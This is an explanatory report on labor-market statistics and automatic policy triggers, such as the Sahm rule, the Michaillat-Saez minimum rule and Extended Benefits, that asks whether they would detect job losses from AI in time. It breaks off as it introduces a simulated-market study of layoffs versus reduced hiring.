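# Early labor market indicators that could trigger policy responses to AI displacement

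## What would an early warning of AI job displacement have to detect?

AI displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings that would otherwise have existed, because AI does the work. If it happens on a large scale, it should show up in government or private statistics on vacancies, hires, wages, layoffs, benefit claims, or unemployment. A legislature can pass a law that raises or extends benefits when such a statistic crosses a threshold and reverses the change when the statistic recovers, with no new vote either time. The statistic and its threshold form a trigger, and a tax or benefit that supports incomes in a downturn without new legislation is an automatic stabilizer. The best-known threshold rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm designed to identify recessions, uses the unemployment rate. AI displacement may take a different course from a recession, and it may affect the unemployment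 rate late or hardly at all.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide displacement in U.S. payroll records through June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI (those whose tasks AI could do or already does) was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. The gap was 15% a year earlier. The economists do not claim that AI caused it.

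### The basic statistics

Most official American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Each month, interviewers ask about 60,000 households a fixed set of questions. Under the rules in the BLS's *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, people are employed if they did any work for pay or profit during the survey week. They are unemployed if they had no job, had actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could have started work. People awaiting recall from a layoff also count as unemployed. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a percentage of the labor force, which is the employed and unemployed combined. The participation rate is the labor force as a percentage of the civilian population aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes.

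A separate survey covers vacancies and staff turnover at about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) defines a vacancy, or job opening, as a specific position that could start within 30 days and that the employer is actively recruiting outsiders to fill. A hire is any addition to the payroll during the month. A separation is any departure from the payroll, including quits, layoffs and discharges, and a small number of others such as retirements and deaths. BLS publishes openings as a share of all filled and unfilled jobs. Economists who compare vacancies with unemployment instead divide openings by the labor force, the denominator of the unemployment rate, and call the result the vacancy rate.

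Data on initial claims come from state benefit offices' records, not a survey. An initial claim is a notice of unemployment that a person files, usually just after losing a job, to ask the state to decide whether they qualify for unemployment insurance. The definition in the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Data Summary Glossary* also includes people who start a second spell of benefits within the same year, so the count is slightly higher than the number of newly jobless applicants.

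### From a changed task to a lost job

Suppose an insurance company employs 100 people to answer customers' questions, and buys AI software that drafts most of the answers. At first, each employee handles more customers, nobody leaves, and official statistics don't change. The company will probably start by making cuts that attract little attention, such as dropping the freelancers who write its help pages. Freelance work may therefore give the earliest signal, but official surveys are poorly suited to detecting it. The turnover survey doesn't count contractors in a client company's vacancies and hires, and a freelancer who has lost 90% of their clients still counts as employed if they did one hour of paid work in the survey week.

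The company may stop there. If cheaper service attracts more customers, the company may need as many staff as before, or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the effect of higher productivity on employment depends on how strongly demand for the product responds, so a change in tasks alone is a poor predictor of job loss.

If demand does not respond enough, the department stops growing next. The company does not advertise the ten new positions it had planned, so vacancies and online job postings fall, or fail to rise when they otherwise would have. Then the company stops replacing people who leave, so hires drop while separations stay the same. A department can shrink a lot this way without anyone losing a job. BLS put the national quit rate at 1.8% of employment a month in October 2025. A department of 100 that lost people at that rate and replaced none of them would have about 80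 left after a year.

Pay for new hires may fall around the same time, because more applicants are competing for fewer jobs and the company can offer less. Pay for existing staff usually falls more slowly.

A company can shrink through attrition only as fast as its staff leave, and people quit less readily when many employers stop replacing leavers at once, because there are fewer places to go. A company that wants to shrink faster has to lay people off, and only then do the figures for layoffs and initial unemployment claims rise. Economists call these two ways in which employment falls the hiring margin and the layoff margin. The hiring margin has more room than most people assume. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports 3.1 million quits in July 2026, compared with 1.7 million layoffs and discharges.

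When an insurer lays off workers, some claim unemployment benefits, while others do not qualify, delay applying or never apply. Those who look for work raise the unemployment rate, whether or not they claim benefits. Those who stop looking leave the labor force, which lowers the rate. In a labor force of 100 with five unemployed, the rate is 5%; if one of the five stops looking, four remain unemployed in a labor force of 99, and the rate is about 4%. Taking a training course does not count as active job search, so a government that responded to AI displacement by sending people on courses could lower the unemployment rate without anybody finding a job.

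The unemployment rate can fall even as jobs are lost, as happened in November 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000, while analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment edged down to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, so a rule based only on the unemployment rate would have recorded an improvement. One economist Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly weak". The figures don't show whether AI caused any of the decline in the labor force, since people also leave it to retire or study.

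The graduate who would have taken one of the ten unadvertised positions never appears in unemployment insurance records, because she has lost no job and files no claim. She counts as unemployed if she keeps applying elsewhere, outside the labor force if she goes back to university, and employed if she takes shifts in a café. Displacement through reduced hiring falls largely on people like her, and it can go on for a long time before it shows up in the layoff figures.

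| What happens at the employer | Signal that should move | When the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks shift to AI and outside help goes first | Freelance demand and prices | Whenever private platforms release data |
| Openings go unposted | Job postings, vacancies | Official vacancies about a month after the month ends; online postings sooner |
| Leavers go unreplaced | Hires, then employment | Hires with vacancies; employment usually in the first days of the next month |
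| More applicants chase each post | Starting pay | Average hourly pay comes with the jobs report, but for all workers together |
| Layoffs | Initial claims, layoffs and discharges | Claims the following week; layoffs with vacancies |
| Former staff look for work | Unemployment rate | Usually in the first days of the next month |
| Some give up | Participation rate | Same release as the unemployment rate |

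Events don't always follow this order. A company can announce layoffs on the day it buys the software, or before the software works. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), finds that some layoffs attributed to AI look more like attempts to free up cash for AI investment or to undo over-hiring during the pandemic. It also cites human resource executives who see AI's effects mainly in employers merging roles and avoiding new hires.

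That would put American employers somewhere in the middle of the table, which fits the claims data. Initial unemployment claims fell to 181,000 in the last week of November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026), which describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market. AI displacement through reduced hiring would produce low claims and weak hiring, but so would employer caution without any AI displacement, and these two series alone cannot distinguish between them.

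### Why decide in advance?

Congress can always act when it sees trouble, as it did in March 2020. Michele Evermore of the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for workers, recounts this history in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). Initial claims for unemployment insurance rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. Within weeks, Congress created three programs: benefits for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance excludes, such as gig workers; extra weeks of benefits for people who had used theirs up; and an additional $600 a week.

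Paying benefits took longer than passing the law. *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that most states began paying benefits under the gig workers' program only by the end of May, about two months after the law passed. The audit traced delays in the states it examined to computer and staffing problems.

The longer delays came when the programs reached the end dates Congress had set. The $600 top-up expired at the end of July 2020 while the parties argued over its size. On August 8 President Trump ordered a substitute of up to $400 a week, which ran out of money on September 5. By Evermore's account, fewer than half the states had it running by then. Trump signed a law restoring a top-up, of $300, on December 27, almost five months after the first had expired.

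By then the other two programs had also lapsed, on December 26. The Century Foundation's *Tardy Stimulus Action Causes Pandemic Unemployment Benefit Delays* reports that states had already told claimants their benefits were ending and begun moving them off the rolls, and then had to reverse course. Five weeks later, only 40 of 53 states and territories were paying benefits under the gig workers' program, 12 of them after a delay of more than two weeks, and 38 were paying the long-term unemployed, according to an AFP report in Deccan Herald, *Trump aid delay snarled US unemployment systems*. The new law gave the long-term unemployed 11 more weeks of benefits but did not cover weeks before December 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*, so someone whose benefits had run out in the autumn received nothing for the weeks in between.

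A trigger would have prevented much of this. If the law had tied the top-up to the unemployment rate, payments would have continued until the rate came down, and states would not have had to switch their systems off and on again. A trigger would have helped less in the first two months, when the obstacle was the state offices themselves. Evermore concludes that Congress should repair ordinary unemployment insurance first, and warns against layering new programs on top of it. That objection applies to any trigger that switches on a benefit states have never administered, though a law passed years ahead would at least give them time to build it. The pandemic is therefore stronger evidence for automatic rules on how long help should last than on how it should begin.

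During the pandemic, Congress could not overlook 6.6 million unemployment claims in a single week. If employers respond to AI by not replacing workers who leave, there may never be such a week, and Congress may never have a date on which it has to act. A rule adopted beforehand would supply one. But a slow decline also leaves more time for deliberation, and there is no past episode of AI displacement to use in setting the threshold, whereas recession rules can be checked against past recessions.

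### Five tests for a signal

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that a good measure of AI's labor market impact has to combine timeliness, detail about particular groups of workers, and verifiable records. A trigger has to meet somewhat greater demands than a research measure because it leads to spending. Five tests cover the main ways a trigger could go wrong.

How early a signal moves depends on where it falls in the insurer's sequence of events. Freelance work and job postings change well before unemployment does, but an early signal also records changes that may never lead to a lost job, such as a shift in tasks that the company later absorbs through growth.

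The publication lag ranges from days for initial claims to about a month for vacancies and hires, and it adds to the time an indicator takes to respond to displacement. Releases can also be cancelled or revised. The 2025 government shutdown led BLS to cancel its September release on job openings. With the November 2026 report, BLS cut its earlier estimates of job growth in September and October by 78,000, so a law would have to specify whether the first or the revised figure counts.

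Distinguishing AI's effects from other causes is probably the hardest requirement. A 2026 research review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, lists other ways in which occupations exposed to AI may differ from the rest, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, and exposure to tariffs. Any of these could produce a gap that looks like an effect of AI. How much this matters depends on the policy being triggered. For ordinary unemployment benefits, the cause is nearly irrelevant, because a laid-off clerk needs the money whether the job was lost to software or a recession. But misidentifying the cause would defeat the purpose of a measure aimed only at AI, such as a tax on automation.

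An early warning would have to detect a fall in hiring as well as layoffs. Unemployment insurance claims leave out graduates who were never hired. The monthly household survey includes them, but its sample is too small to reliably detect the loss of a few tens of thousands of entry-level jobs. BLS gives a 90% chance that the survey's estimate of total unemployment is within about 300,000 of the true number. The payroll data behind the finding on young workers cover millions of people, but only full-time employees, and few from firms with fewer than ten workers.

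The last test is how easily something other than the labor market can distort the figure. Seasonal adjustment is unreliable enough around Thanksgiving that one economist told the Associated Press that the 181,000 claims were "good, but difficult to trust". AI can also distort job postings directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which it led employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. Companies may also distort the figures deliberately, since, as Brookings observes, a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for a layoff than admit to having hired too many people. A policy trigger would change that incentive and might reverse it. If layoffs that companies attributed to AI led to a tax, companies would have good reason to stop mentioning AI.

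## How do existing automatic triggers such as the Sahm rule work?

Since 1970, American law has included an automatic trigger that extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising. The Sahm rule is better known, but it is not law. Claudia Sahm designed it to start payments to households, which Congress never adopted.

### The Sahm rule

In 2001 and again in 2008, Congress sent money to households to keep them spending through a recession. Both times it had to pass a law first, and in 2008 the Internal Revenue Service estimated that it would then need another 60 days to program its computers. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, Sahm proposed that the government set the amounts and build the payment systems before the next recession, and that a rise in the unemployment rate trigger the payments. Her chapter appeared in a 2019 Brookings book of proposals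 for automatic stabilizers, which also covered Medicaid, food aid and infrastructure.

The rule compares the average unemployment rate of the latest three months with the lowest such average of the previous 12 months. If u(t) is the unemployment rate in month t, then:

ū(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3

S(t) = ū(t) − min[ū(t−1), ū(t−2), …, ū(t−12)]

The rule signals a recession when S(t) reaches 0.5 percentage points. The published rates for the summer of 2024 show the calculation at work:

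| Month (2024) | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Lowest average in previous 12 months | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 4.0% | 3.90 | 3.53 | 0.37 |
| June | 4.1% | 4.00 | 3.57 | 0.43 |
| July | 4.3% | 4.13 | 3.60 | 0.53 |
| August | 4.2% | 4.20 | 3.63 | 0.57 |

In July, the average of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 was 4.13. The lowest average of the previous year was 3.60, from May to July 2023, when the monthly rates were 3.7, 3.6 and 3.5. The difference was 0.53, so the rule signaled a recession. The 12-month low rises from row to row because the oldest average drops out of the window each month, so the rule measures how fast unemployment rises. It would never signal if unemployment climbed steadily by 0.4 points a year.

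Sahm wanted a rule that would trigger payments in every recession and at no other time. She used a three-month average of the unemployment rate because the monthly figures are noisy. She used a change instead of a fixed level because the normal rate of unemployment shifts over time. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates of it range from 6.2% in 1978 to 4.6% in 2019. In the data since 1970, a rise of 0.5 percentage points had occurred only during recessions or soon after them. A lower threshold would have triggered payments in June 2003, when there was no recession. Michaillat and Saez (2024) calculate in *Has the Recession Started?* that the rise reached about 0.5 points that month.

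The first payments would total 0.7% of GDP. Every adult would get the same amount, and parents would get half that amount for each child. In Sahm's example from the Great Recession, the three-month average unemployment rate was 5.0% in April 2008, up 0.5 points from a year earlier, so the government would have paid out $100 billion, or about $500 to a single person and $1,000 to a couple. By April 2009 the average had reached 8.5%, more than 2 points above its level at the first payment, which met her condition for a second round of the same size.

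After that, payments would shrink as unemployment fell, and stop once the rate was within 2 points of its starting level. If unemployment started at 5%, peaked at 10% and then fell to 9%, the payment would be (9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2), or two-thirds of the original. Sahm added the 2-point condition because the early rise in unemployment is a poor predictor of a recession's severity. The early increases in 2001 and 2008 were similar, but unemployment went on to rise more than twice as much in the Great Recession as in the 2001 recession.

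Sahm also described a weaker version for legislators reluctant to give up control. Congress would design the payment and prepare the systems in advance, but the trigger would only prompt a vote.

### Its record, and the false alarm of 2024

Sahm tested the rule on the unemployment figures policymakers had at the time, before later revisions. It signaled all six recessions from the mid-1970s to 2008, on average within three months of their start. She found one false alarm in the earlier postwar data, in 1959, and a recession followed it six months later. Michaillat and Saez found that the rule detected all nine recessions between 1960 and 2022 without a false alarm.

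The rule does much worse before the Second World War. In 1934 the gap reached 4 percentage points although the economy was not in recession. In the 1990 recession it peaked at 1.5 points, so any threshold high enough to avoid a false signal in 1934 would have failed to detect that recession.

Sahm wrote in *The Sahm Rule and expertise on recessions*, a web page with data to December 2023, that the rule had triggered "within, but never outside, every recession since the 1970s". In July 2024 the indicator reached 0.53, which triggered the rule. The policy research group Employ America wrote that August that it did not think the economy was in recession, and that Sahm did not think so either.

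The July signal depended on rounding. The Sahm rule uses the unemployment rate published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is rounded to one decimal place. Michaillat and Saez recalculated the rate from the underlying numbers of jobseekers and people in the labor force, and got a gap of 0.49 in July and 0.54 in August, so the rule signaled a month later. That difference would have moved the date of a payment worth roughly $200 billion (0.7% of GDP in 2024).

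No recession followed the Sahm rule's signal. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, sets the official dates of U.S. recessions. According to Michaillat's *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025, updated October 2026), the committee has announced recessions an average of 6.3 months after they began, and it announced the Great Recession after 11 months. More than two years after the Sahm rule's signal, the pandemic recession of 2020 was still the last one on the committee's list. Michaillat treats 2023–2024 as a slowdown that set off several recession rules by mistake.

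Employ America argues that the rule captures a real pattern, in which unemployment seldom rises by only a little. The small rise in 2024 was an exception. The group thinks there have been too few recessions since the Second World War to support a reliable statistical rule, especially since the economy has changed so much over that time. The same objection applies more strongly to AI displacement, which has no past episodes.

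### Adding vacancies: the minimum rule

Michaillat and Saez wanted a rule that would signal sooner. Their minimum rule, also known as the Michez rule, requires unemployment to rise and vacancies to fall together. It treats the vacancy rate (job openings as a share of the labor force) as a mirror image of unemployment. If v̄(t) is the three-month average of the vacancy rate, then:

û(t) = ū(t) − min[ū(t), ū(t−1), …, ū(t−12)]

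v̂(t) = max[v̄(t), v̄(t−1), …, v̄(t−12)] − v̄(t)

x(t) = min[û(t), v̂(t)]

The unemployment gap û(t) is the Sahm gap, except that the 12-month window includes the current month, so the result can't be negative. The vacancy gap v̂(t) is how far vacancies have fallen from their recent peak. The indicator x(t) is the smaller of the two gaps. If unemployment is up by 0.6 points and vacancies are down by 0.2, x(t) is 0.2. The 2024 draft set the threshold for a possible recession at 0.3.

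The indicator x(t), the smaller of the unemployment and vacancy gaps, rises more slowly than the Sahm indicator but usually crosses its threshold first because that threshold is lower. The Sahm rule needs a threshold of 0.5 because unemployment sometimes rises by nearly that much without a recession, as it did in June 2003. Vacancies had fallen much less from their peak at that time, so x(t) reached only 0.28. Vacancies also give false signals, as in July 1967, when there was no matching rise in unemployment. Because the errors in the two series tend to come at different times, taking the smaller gap removes most of them, and a threshold of 0.3 is enough to avoid false alarms between 1960 and 2022.

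The size of the minimum rule's advantage over the Sahm rule depends on the version of the paper. In the 2024 draft, the average delay between the start of a recession and the signal was 0.8 months for the minimum rule and 2.1 months for the Sahm rule. The journal version, Michaillat and Saez's *Has the Recession Started?* (2025), revised these averages to 1.2 and 2.7 months and gave maximum delays of 3 and 7 months. In the draft's comparison, however, the Sahm rule was two months ahead in 2008 because vacancies were slow to drop at the start of the Great Recession.

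The paper also works around the publication lag for vacancies. The official count of job openings refers to the last business day of a month, while the unemployment survey covers a week near the middle. The paper therefore pairs late-November openings with December unemployment, and both figures come out in early January.

The draft has an upper threshold as well, at 0.8, above which a recession is certain. The indicator peaked at 0.81 in the recession that began in 1960, so anything higher would have missed it. Between 0.3 and 0.8 the authors turn the indicator into a probability. They assume that there is one true threshold somewhere in this band and that every position in the band is equally likely. The probability of a recession is then the fraction of the band that the indicator has covered. In August 2024, x(t) was 0.54:

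(0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.48, or 48%

This number is sensitive to the sample period. When the data are extended back to 1929, the 1937 recession lowers the upper threshold to 0.6, and the probability for the same month rises to 80%. Employ America has a more basic objection to the formula. In the period used to build the rule, every reading of 0.3 or more came with a recession, so based on that period the probability at 0.3 should be 100%, yet the formula gives zero. The indicator also usually crosses 0.3 after a recession has begun, so there must be some risk of recession at lower readings too. The formula is best understood as a measure of uncertainty about where to set the threshold.

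The minimum rule gave the same false alarm as the Sahm rule, but earlier, when its indicator crossed 0.3 between March and April 2024. The journal version, with thresholds of 0.29 and 0.81, gives a recession probability of 27% for December 2024. The Econbrowser blog post *Michaillat-Saez Recession Indicator* (June 2025) reported that the indicator had fallen a good deal but was still above the lower threshold. A month later, Michaillat's *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (2025) used a newer method that searches through many possible rules, and estimated a 71% probability that the country had been in recession in May 2025. His October 2026 paper, whose data cover the whole episode, puts the probability for August 2026 at zero.

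Adding vacancies protects a rule from random errors in one series, but the 2024 signal reflected real weakening. Unemployment had risen, vacancies had fallen, and industrial production contracted for part of the period, but the economy did not enter a recession. Triggering under those conditions is a clear mistake for a payment meant to fight recessions, but a much smaller one for a benefit that goes only to people out of work.

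The rule misses changes that appear in only one of the two series. For example, if companies stop advertising jobs and the people who would have filled them go back to university, vacancies fall but unemployment does not rise, so x(t) stays near zero.

### Counting states, and trying the rule abroad

National figures can hide how widely a problem has spread. *A New Labor Market Stress Indicator* (Garimella, Jordà and Singh, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, applies the Sahm test to each state separately and counts the states that meet it. Since 1949, the count has never exceeded 27 outside recessions and has reached at least 42 in every recession. The paper rounds these figures to thresholds of 30 and 40, and the country has been in recession whenever 30 or more states met the test at once.

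In July 2024 the count was 25 states, with 47% of the national labor force, compared with about three-quarters in past recessions. Texas, Pennsylvania and Georgia were not on the list in 2024, so this index would have avoided the false alarm. But its thresholds were set in 2025, when the outcome was already known.

On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 perfectly separates recession months from the rest, the state count scores 0.87, the Sahm rule 0.86 and the minimum rule's indicator 0.93. A model that combines all three with the gap between long- and short-term interest rates scores 0.96.

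A weekly version of the index uses claims for unemployment benefits instead of the unemployment rate. Many unemployed people never claim, so a rate built from claims runs lower than the official one, and the weekly index lowers the threshold for each state from 0.5 to about 0.2 points to match. State offices kept producing claims data during the 2025 government shutdown, which interrupted the official state unemployment rates. In the week ending December 6, 2025, five states with about 7% of the labor force met the test. Because the index measures how widely unemployment has risen across states, it would respond poorly to AI displacement concentrated in a few cities or in one occupation, however severe.

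The Sahm rule works less well outside the United States. In Japan, where unemployment moves little, the standard version detects only 4 of 11 recessions, according to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026). In a 2026 study of 32 countries, the OECD set each country's threshold to best balance false alarms against missed recessions. Japan's threshold was 0.1.

In many countries the indicator hovers around the threshold and crosses it repeatedly, so the OECD counts only the "initial alert month", the first month at or above the threshold after at least six months below it. If two such months belong to the same recession, only the earlier one counts.

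Even with these adjustments, the results are much weaker than in the United States. Of 154 initial alerts, 37% had no recession within 12 months before or after. Among the rest, 23% came before the recession, 29% within a month of its start, and 48% later. On average the rule missed 31% of recessions, although in ten countries it missed none. The OECD tested these thresholds on the same recessions they were fitted to, so a government that adopted one should expect somewhat worse results.

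### Extended Benefits, the trigger already in law

Extended Benefits is a joint federal and state program for people who have used up their regular unemployment insurance, which lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. When unemployment in a state is high, the program provides 13 more weeks at the same weekly amount, and some states offer up to 7 further weeks when unemployment is extremely high, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Extended Benefits*. The federal government normally pays half the cost.

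The program switches on and off state by state, and it uses two different measures. The total unemployment rate is the familiar one from the household survey. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people drawing regular benefits as a share of the workers whom unemployment insurance covers. The Hawaii Department of Labor and Industrial Relations sets out the compulsory test, and the National Employment Law Project (NELP) the optional one on total unemployment. Together with the other options in federal law, they are:

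| Measure | Level required | Look-back condition | Extra weeks | Must states use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, 13 weeks | At least 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | 13 | Yes |
| Insured rate, 13 weeks | At least 6% | None | 13 | No |
| Total rate, three months | At least 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years | 13 | No |
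| Total rate, three months | At least 8% | The same 110% | 20 | No |

The look-back condition keeps benefits from running permanently in states where unemployment is always high, but it also ends them during a long slump. To keep benefits on, a state's insured unemployment rate must be at least 120% of its average over the previous two years. Suppose the rate jumps from 3% to 5.5% and stays there. The threshold is 3.6% in the first year, 5.1% in the second and 6.6% in the third, so the extra benefits stop in the third year even though the rate hasn't fallen. NELP's *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015) notes that a state's unemployment rate "has to keep rising to keep EB triggered on ...".

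This happened after the Great Recession. Congress anticipated it and, in December 2010, temporarily allowed states to compare their rates with those of three years earlier as well. Only some states adopted the change. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011-38* (2011) lists Alabama's total unemployment rate as of October 2, 2011 as 9.9%, which was 108% of its rate one year earlier and 98% of its rate two years earlier, both below the 110% threshold. But it was 202% of the rate three years earlier, and since Alabama had adopted the longer look-back, its residents could still draw 20 extra weeks of benefits.

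Arizona had kept the two-year look-back, and its extra benefits had ended on June 11. Its unemployment rate was 9.3%, which was 94% and 93% of the rates in the two previous years but 155% of the rate three years earlier, so a three-year look-back would have kept the benefits going. To qualify under the two-year look-back, Arizona's unemployment rate would have had to rise to nearly 11%.

The same notice shows why the compulsory test is so weak. Alabama's insured rate was 2.49% and Arizona's 3.03%, far below the required 5%, when more than 9% of each state's labor force was unemployed. The insured rate leaves out people who never qualified for benefits, as well as those who have used up their regular benefits, whom the program is supposed to help. The rate therefore tends to fall as people stay out of work longer.

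In 2020 only the insured rate caused problems. The look-back was no obstacle because unemployment had been very low before the pandemic. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020), for December 6, lists a total unemployment rate of 7.0% for Arkansas, almost double its rates in the two previous years. That would have easily met the optional test, but Arkansas relied on the insured rate, which had dropped to 2.60%, and its extra benefits had ended on October 17. Arizona, with a total rate of 6.9%, was about to lose its extra benefits on December 12 because its insured rate had slipped to 4.78%.

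Once a state's benefits switch off, the law normally keeps them off for at least 13 weeks, even if unemployment jumps again. Congress let states ignore that waiting period in the relief law of December 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's guidance letter to the states, *Continued Assistance for Unemployed Workers Act of 2020*. In both downturns, Congress had to pass emergency changes to a program that was meant to work automatically.

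Extended Benefits can also start late. Alabama's began on March 29, 2009, almost 15 months after the recession began, whereas the Sahm rule had signaled in April 2008. The delay does less harm than it seems to, since few people need extra weeks until they have used up their regular ones. The more serious defect is that Extended Benefits can end while unemployment is still high, because the look-back compares unemployment with its recent level, which is itself high after two bad years. Sahm's proposed payments would use a fixed baseline, continuing until unemployment came back to within 2 percentage points of its level at the first payment. If AI displacement raised unemployment permanently, a trigger with a moving baseline would end benefits after a few years, whether or not the recipients had found work.

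## Would the unemployment rate show AI displacement in time?

The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, from 4.5% a year earlier. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes BLS data, gives 4.2% for September and 4.1% for October, so the latest three-month average is 4.10%. The lowest such average in the previous 12 months was 4.13%. The Sahm indicator, which is the difference between the two, is therefore about −0.03, well below the 0.5 that signals a recession. It has been near zero for months. Sahm, in *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, reported 0.10 for May and 0.00 for September.

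The unemployment rate can fall even while AI displaces workers, because it depends on how many people want work as well as on how many jobs exist. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, compares estimates of break-even job growth, the number of jobs the economy must add each month to hold the unemployment rate steady. Break-even growth was about 100,000 for decades. Retirement and lower immigration have reduced it, and recent estimates range from 77,000 (the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City) to slightly below zero (the Dallas Fed). Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month from September to November, which is enough to lower the unemployment rate according to most of these estimates.

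Suppose AI removes 50,000 job openings a month. If the labor force needs 100,000 new jobs a month and employers would otherwise have created that many, the number of unemployed people grows by 600,000 in a year, which raises the unemployment rate by about 0.35 percentage points. If the labor force isn't growing and employers would otherwise have created 50,000 jobs a month, the unemployment rate doesn't change, even though AI removed just as many openings.

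### Slow rises and small groups

The Sahm rule can miss a large rise in unemployment if the rise is slow enough. If the rate goes up by the same amount m every month, the three-month average also rises by m a month, and the lowest average of the previous 12 is always the oldest:

S(t) = ū(t) − ū(t−12) = 12m

The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its low from the previous 12 months. If unemployment rises steadily, it must therefore rise by at least 0.5 points a year, or about 0.042 points a month, to trigger the rule. A steady rise of 0.4 points a year would never trigger it, even though unemployment would go from 4% to 6% in five years, leaving about 3.4 million more people out of work in today's labor force. A 6% rate would also fall short of the 6.5% test for Extended Benefits.

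The minimum rule does somewhat better because its threshold is about 0.3. It would signal on this path if the vacancy rate also fell by at least 0.3 points over the year. A longer look-back would also help, since the gap on this path is 2 points when measured against the lowest average of the previous five years. But the indicator would then stay high for years after an ordinary recession.

Sampling error moves the published unemployment rate by a tenth or two of a percentage point from month to month, so an indicator that should sit at 0.4 would probably touch 0.5 at some point in five years. The date payments began would then depend on chance.

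Displacement can also be fast but limited to a small group of workers. A group's effect on the national unemployment rate is roughly its share of the labor force, times the fraction of its jobs that disappear, times the fraction of the people affected who count as unemployed.

| Group's share of the labor force | Jobs lost | Of whom unemployed | Rise in the national rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | All | 0.2 points |
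| 2% | 10% | Half | 0.1 points |
| 2% | 25% | All | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 10% | Half | 0.5 points |

A group that makes up 2% of the labor force has about 3.4 million people, roughly the size of a large profession. If it lost a tenth of its jobs and everyone affected looked for work, unemployment within the group would rise from 4% to almost 14%, but the national rate would rise only from 4.0% to 4.2%. That is only twice the increase between August and September 2026, when the national rate went from 4.1% to 4.2% before returning to 4.1% in October. To trigger the Sahm rule on its own, the group would have to lose a quarter of its jobs within about a year.

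Young workers in the payroll data are a real case of roughly this size. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Early-career workers held 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample at the start of that period (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). If two-fifths of them worked in those occupations, the loss comes to about 0.3% of employment. Over three and a half years, that would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the unemployment rate, even if every missing worker was looking for a job.

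### People the rate leaves out

Many displaced workers may not be looking for work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 7.1 million people were unemployed in October 2026. Another 6.0 million wanted a job but were outside the labor force, so they were not counted as unemployed. About 1.6 million of them were available for work and had looked in the past year, though not in the past four weeks. These included 448,000 "discouraged workers", who believed there were no jobs for them.

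Others have work, but less of it than they want. In October, 4.8 million people were working part-time because their employer had cut their hours or they couldn't find a full-time job. That was 339,000 more than in September, while the number of unemployed fell by 41,000. Adding the involuntary part-timers and the 1.6 million recent jobseekers to the unemployed gives a broader rate of about 7.9% for October, up from 7.6% in September, while the official rate fell from 4.2% to 4.1%. BLS publishes broader measures like this every month, so a trigger could use one without a new survey.

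Even a broader rate doesn't reflect the pay cut when a claims handler loses a job at $35 an hour and takes one in a warehouse at $20, because she is employed both before and after. The household survey includes self-employed people, unlike the employer survey behind the monthly job count, so a freelance translator whose work drops from 35 hours a week to 10 could count as an involuntary part-timer. But if she keeps working 35 hours at half her old rates, none of these figures change.

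Departures from the labor force are the hardest to interpret. The participation rate fell from 62.5% to 61.8% in the year to November 2026. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argues that the labor force most likely did not shrink over that year, although Rainey reports a decline of 1 million and Wolfers also describes it as shrinking. Each January BLS adopts new population estimates without revising earlier months, so a comparison across January mixes two population counts. In an experimental BLS series that corrects for this, the labor force grew by 337,000 over the year. Berger's comparison is the better guide because it uses the same population estimates throughout. A trigger based on participation would need the corrected series, or a routine January update could set it off.

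The labor force fell by 178,000 in November, which is also too small a change to interpret. BLS does not treat a monthly change in household survey employment as statistically significant unless it is at least about 650,000.

### Lost hiring and layoffs in a simulated market

Whether displaced workers are counted as unemployed depends partly on how employers cut jobs, because laid-off workers are more likely to look for work than people who were never hired. The choice between layoffs and reduced hiring may depend on what AI costs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) tests this with a computer model of a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people.

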